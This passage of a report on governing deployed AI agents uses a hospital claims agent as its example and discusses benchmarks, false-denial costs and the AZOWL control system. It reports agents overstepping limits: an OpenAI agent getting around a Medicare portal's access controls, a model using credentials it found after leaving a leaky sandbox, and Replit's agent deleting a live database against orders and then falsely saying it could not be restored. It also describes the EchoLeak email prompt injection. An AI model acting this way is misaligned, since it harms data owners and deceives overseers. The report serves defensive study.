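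Prompts that told the agent how to choose what to share reduced leaks to between 12.5% and 15.4% and raised the share of scenarios with all the required items by 16 to 23 percentage points. These tests included no attacker, so they do not show that prompts can replace enforcement, but they do show that an outside check needs information about the task. If a filter were told that claim 4471 was about a knee, it could keep the surgical notes and remove the therapy notes.

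### Counting only work done within the rules

Separate scores for task completion and leaks can hide how rarely an agent completes a task without leaking. AgentCIBench's figures can be used to calculate a range for how often each model did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest completion rate, so a hospital that looked only at completion would choose it. But it leaked in 98.3% of scenarios, so it can have shared everything required without a leak in at most 1.7% of them. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 did both in between 67.5% and 81.2% of scenarios.

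Some researchers therefore count a task as a success only if the agent also stayed secure. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) calls this "secure task success". In its system, the agent tries again after a check rejects its output. Across 2,240 attacked AgentDojo runs, the agent completed 1,640 tasks, and 1,607 of these counted as secure (71.7% of all runs). The paper reports no successful attacks.

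The combined score is useful because it distinguishes a control that only blocks actions from one that also helps the agent recover. Both may stop the same attacks, but the agent finishes more work if it can replace a rejected action with a proper one. The comparison with an undefended agent is less convincing because that agent achieved secure task success in only 9 of 120 attack-free runs. This is far below the usual AgentDojo results and suggests that something in the set-up held the agent back.

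Even a combined score covers only the rules written into the test. An agent could complete a task securely by this measure and still read records it did not need.

### From benchmark scores to a hospital

Progent allows 1% of attacks in the test. Inferring that it would prevent 99% of unauthorised actions by a hospital's own agents assumes that the test and the hospital are similar in several ways, most of which are doubtful.

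The people who write a benchmark's policies often know which attacks it contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which tests a system called Fides on the AgentDojo benchmark, labels as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets. This clearly tests whether Fides enforces its labels, but a hospital has no list of the fields that an attacker will use. It could label all outside data as untrusted, but this would lead to more refusals.

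Good policies can also determine a benchmark's result before the test begins. Hagverdiyev defined harm in the paired replay as anything outside the tokens' scope, so the scoped tokens stopped every harmful request. Zhu and Wang's system let through no unjustified actions with hand-written intent certificates, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts when language models wrote the certificates. This problem affects Progent's main result less, because a model wrote most of its policies without information about the attacks.

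Most tests also use fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to a filter generally succeed more often than such tests suggest. For controls that check each call against a policy, *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published test with adaptive attacks. It used a single template against Progent, and the defence held. Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of adaptive attack and found only a small increase in attack success. These results are encouraging but limited evidence for a control that would have to work for years.

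The benchmark tasks are short and the data is tidy. AgentDojo's longest user tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and each task starts afresh, whereas a claims agent might handle several claims in one session. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could then remain inactive until a later task gives the agent the tool needed to carry it out. AgentDojo did not cover this case.

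A control can also score well because the agent would have failed to carry out the attack anyway. In the standard set-up of *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded, but the agent often put off financial actions when the instructions were vague. It might have done the same with a legitimate payment, so the researchers added a prompt telling it to act more independently. AgentDyn's attack rates were low for a similar reason, as most of the defences built on GPT-4o were so strict that they also stopped useful work. In *Bounded Agents*, some harmful calls ran but did not count as successful attacks because the agent had not yet read the data the attacker wanted.

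A low attack rate is weak evidence that a control works if the agent also completes few ordinary tasks, which a test with the attack removed can help detect. If the agent completes most of them, researchers still have to check a log of individual calls to see which harmful calls it made and what stopped each one, because total scores don't show this.

### How false denials add up

Few of these evaluations report false denials directly, and a drop in task success indicates them only roughly. Zhou and Zhang want future benchmarks to measure how often a system interrupts users and how long its checks take, as well as how many tasks it completes.

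Suppose the enforcement layer wrongly refuses 2% of the calls that the claims agent needs, a claim takes 20 calls, and each refusal is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false denial in a claim is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 1 − 0.668 = 33.2%

For every 100 claims, the layer would refuse about 40 legitimate calls and disrupt about 33 claims. The effect on task success depends on how well the agent recovers. Suppose the agent would finish 80% of claims without the layer.

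| After a false denial | Calls that ruin the task | Claims finished |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never recovers | 2% | 53% |
| The agent recovers three times in four | 0.5% | 72% |
| The agent always recovers | 0% | 80% |

The same layer could therefore reduce the hospital's task success by 27 percentage points, or not at all. To keep the chance of any false denial in a 20-call claim below 5%, the layer could wrongly refuse at most about one in 390 needed calls.

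Errors are rarely independent, because a faulty rule fails the same way every time. The bank gateway would have blocked every first payment to a new recipient and no payment to a known one. At a rate of 2%, the hospital's 40 refusals could fall on 40 different claims, or all on two claims in which the layer refuses every call. The hospital could pass two blocked claims to a clerk, but refusals spread over 40 claims would interrupt staff throughout the day. To find out which pattern it has, the hospital would need to record the refusals for each claim and whether the agent finished the claim.

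## Incidents and deployments in 2025 and 2026

In real incidents, unlike in benchmarks, nobody wrote the policies to fit the attacks, so an incident can reveal how a control failed. Incidents can't be used to estimate how often controls fail, because nobody counted the uneventful runs.

Two of the four incidents described here occurred while OpenAI or an outside tester was evaluating an agent. The other two involved products that customers could already use. None involved a hospital, bank or public body losing control of an agent that it operated.

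### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

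Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had opened patient records. The government described the impact as minor and was more critical of how long OpenAI took to report the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
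| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public in Australia |
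| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

On OpenAI's side, the agent's internet access seems to have been too broad. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the agent used an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating and that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A list of permitted websites would probably not have stopped the agent, because the list would likely have included the portal, an obvious source of figures on medical spending. OpenAI would have had to limit what the agent could do on each site, for example by letting it only read published pages.

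The portal's access controls initially blocked the agent, but Albanese said that it then found a way around them and reached the files. The portal was an old system, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

The incident also shows that when an enforcement layer refuses an action, the agent may look for a forbidden route that nobody has blocked instead of a permitted one. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the layer pause the task and alert a person after several refusals on the same target.

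Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the breach while it was happening. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed it. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to send it because it wanted to understand the facts first, but would now notify affected organisations even with partial information.

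More incidents also came to light as OpenAI searched its logs. In September, the government knew of three other Australian websites that the agent might have visited, and described those visits as normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none.

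Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet improperly. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, compared with about 12 weeks for the Medicare breach. However, the alarm did not prevent the New South Wales hack. Staff can stop a training run after an alarm to limit further damage, but an enforcement layer would have to refuse the first improper request.

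For a hospital, the Medicare case is mainly a warning about agents run by outsiders. The hospital's enforcement layer governs only its own agents. If an outside agent reaches the records system, the only protection is the checks built into that system and the network. The parliamentary inquiry made a similar point when it urged the government to review the protections on all its data repositories immediately, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

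On 10 November, the government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety requirements for companies that develop the most advanced AI, including independent evaluation of their models and prompt reporting of incidents. A new regulator would enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the inquiry's final report, notes that the report's 46 recommendations do not themselves change the law. The proposed requirements for AI developers would not oblige a hospital to put an enforcement layer in front of its own agent, but they could help hospitals because more incident reports would show which controls fail in practice.

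### Other agents under test

In a second incident, an OpenAI model broke into an outside organisation's website while the security firm Irregular was evaluating the model's hacking abilities. The model also found and used credentials for operating the site. The test environment was meant to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. OpenAI said that the model had not made a sophisticated escape. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected organisations were told.

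The tester thought it had network isolation, but that control was missing. A hospital could make the same mistake with any setting, so it should test each control on the live system instead of relying on the configuration file. For example, before the claims agent starts work, the hospital could use the agent's login to request `export_records` on a dummy record and confirm that the enforcement layer blocks the request. It should repeat the test after each software update.

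According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

This matters to any hospital that hopes better models will make outside controls unnecessary. The two commercial models in Hagverdiyev's paired replay made no out-of-scope requests, but those attacks were simple and fixed. If a later model from a leading developer can still exceed its scope, a hospital cannot assume that each upgrade will stay within scope at least as reliably as the last. However, the report is second-hand and includes no failure rate, so it does not show how often a hospital's agent would do the same.

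### Two products in use

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product and described the events publicly as they happened. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin restored the data, even though the agent had told him he could not.

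Lemkin gave his instruction in the conversation, but the agent's database access still allowed deletion. The instruction was outside the path of the action, so it could not block the deletion. A prompt telling the claims agent to leave psychotherapy notes alone has the same weakness. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the agent could make the same mistake on a copy without deleting live data.

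The agent's false statement about recovery is a practical reason not to rely on an agent's own account of whether an action is reversible.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using its user's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering an unrelated question, it might pass internal information to the outsider, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said that no customers had been affected, so the leak is known only from a demonstration.

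Copilot could read only what its user could read. That limit worked as designed but was much too broad for a single question. Copilot doesn't need to search patients' bills to tell the claims clerk when a meeting starts. Granting access separately for each question would have narrowed what Copilot could read, and labeling the outsider's email with its source could have kept its contents from determining where data went.

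Microsoft also had a filter meant to detect hidden instructions, but Aim Security's researchers got past it. Such a filter can reduce the number of successful attacks, and giving the agent narrower access limits the damage from those the filter misses.

### What AZOWL AgentOps enforces

These incidents mostly show what happens without adequate controls. A hospital that wants to learn how controls work in a live system needs a detailed account of one. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system for assigning work to agents and supervising that work. The paper is a draft by the system's developer, but it carefully distinguishes what ran on deployed machines from what ran only in a laboratory.

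AZOWL separates talking to an agent from giving it work. For example, a question about a report creates no task, but if the user asks the agent to deliver the report, the system creates a task with its own number and checks whether the sender may assign it. A program called a runner then claims the task and receives a lease, a time-limited record that it owns the work. The lease does not cover protected actions, which need a separate permission and sometimes a person's approval.

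| Control | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents on customers' PCs start read-only, with no permitted tools | Default setting |
| Software checks the runner's role, tool, task and lease before it reads an inventory | Active on one PC |
| A report waits for approval of a specific plan and specific input files | Observed for one report |
| An unresolved discrepancy prevents the completion of a ticket, even after approval | Observed on sample records, with tickets registered under a human operator's authority |
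| A change of recipient after approval stops delivery | Tested only with a mock service |
| An agent creates a ticket after approval | Designed, but the deployed runner has no tool for it |
| An agent drafts workflows for developers to review | Proposed |

The best-documented deployed run took place on 19 November. Hong traced a request to read an inventory, from its submission to the result, which listed eight assets. The records showed which runner had picked up the task and which tool it had called. The result had the same digital fingerprint on the PC and the central service. This is good evidence that an operator can reconstruct what an agent did, but the run involved no attempt to exceed the agent's authority.

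In laboratory tests of refusals, Hong compared AZOWL's components with an application built on LangGraph, a general framework for agents, under 14 conditions. Each system ran once per condition, for 28 runs in total. Neither system let an agent hand over work without permission, and neither sent anything when the address changed after approval. When a program crashed after a delivery but before the confirmation arrived, neither system delivered twice. Both looked up the earlier delivery if they could, and otherwise stopped for a person to resolve the problem.

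AZOWL already had many of the checks on who may assign work and where it goes, whereas the LangGraph application needed its own code for them. Both systems behaved correctly, so the comparison does not show that AZOWL is safer. All the test data was synthetic, and every protected write went to a mock service.

Hong also reports two weaknesses. In a separate test, a check on direct commands accepted a changed target because the new target was in the approved category. At the hospital, a check like this might treat approval to write to one insurer as approval to write to any insurer. The second weakness is that a monitor for agents' shell commands can flag them only after they have run. Like OpenAI's alarm, it helps with investigation but does not prevent the first harmful action.

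The evidence behind the draft is not public, so outsiders cannot check the logs. AZOWL has not yet been tested with an agent that has real write access, which would be a much harder test than reading an inventory.

### Figures from live use

A hospital judging a system like AZOWL would want to know how many calls the controls refused, how many of those refusals were wrong, and how much staff time they took. Hong gives none of these figures. They are not available from Services Australia's records either, because the agency was the target of an agent, not its operator.

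Anthropic and OpenAI's published figures on their automatic reviewers include live use, but mostly concern programmers. A programmer can often retry a blocked command in another form within seconds, while a blocked letter about a claim may wait until a clerk is free.

Surveys by security vendors are weaker evidence. In a survey published in 2025 by SailPoint, which sells identity and access management software, 80% of companies said that their agents had taken unintended actions. An "unintended action" could be anything from a wrongly named file to a disclosure of patient data, and the survey gives no rate per task. SailPoint also benefits if readers conclude that they need more control over their agents.

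A hospital could produce better figures from its own enforcement layer by having someone who did not write the rules judge a random sample of a month's refusals. It would also need a sample of allowed calls, because a log of refusals does not include improper actions that the layer allowed.

### Running costs

Writing the first policies is only part of the work. In AZOWL, a developer has to list each step of a workflow with its inputs, required tools and expected outputs, and connect it to a registered runner. Before an agent can create tickets, somebody also has to build a tool that checks the assignment and the approved contents of each ticket. A hospital that adds a tool to its claims agent would have similar work to do, even if the policy were only a few lines long.

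Updating the system can cause failures even without an attack. Hong describes inventory reads on four versions of AZOWL's client software. Only the first and last versions produced a verified result. On one version, the model lacked a required capability. On another, the role checks passed but a shared profile lacked the location of the runner's credentials. Such failures don't endanger patients' data, but staff still have to investigate them, and to the clerk they look much like false denials.

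Staff time is likely to be the largest cost. Suppose each claim the agent handles saves a clerk ten minutes, each false denial takes five minutes to resolve, and maintaining the rules takes four hours a month. These times are invented. Suppose also that 100 claims produce 40 false denials, as in the earlier example of a layer that wrongly refuses 2% of calls. The net time saved then depends on how long the clerk spends reviewing each letter.

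| Claims per month | Three minutes per letter | Six minutes per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 hours saved | 40 minutes lost |
| 1,000 | About 79 hours saved | About 29 hours saved |

At 100 claims a month, a more careful review turns a small saving into a loss. The hospital would do better to fix the rules that cause false denials, or to limit the agent to a type of claim common enough to justify the maintenance. Having clerks review letters faster could also reduce the loss, but it would weaken the safeguard.

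The delay from checking calls matters much less when ordinary code makes the decision. The slowest median in the paired-replay test was 24 milliseconds per request, so 20 calls would take about half a second in total. Checks that use a language model take longer, and delay was one reason Salesforce switched off masking for its agents. Waiting for a person to decide takes longer still, especially if a query arrives on a Friday evening.

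Investigating past actions can also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. A hospital would have far smaller logs, and could make them much easier to search by recording the task, tool, target and policy decision for each call. A database query could then show whether the agent had ever opened psychotherapy notes while answering an insurer, without a model having to reread every conversation.
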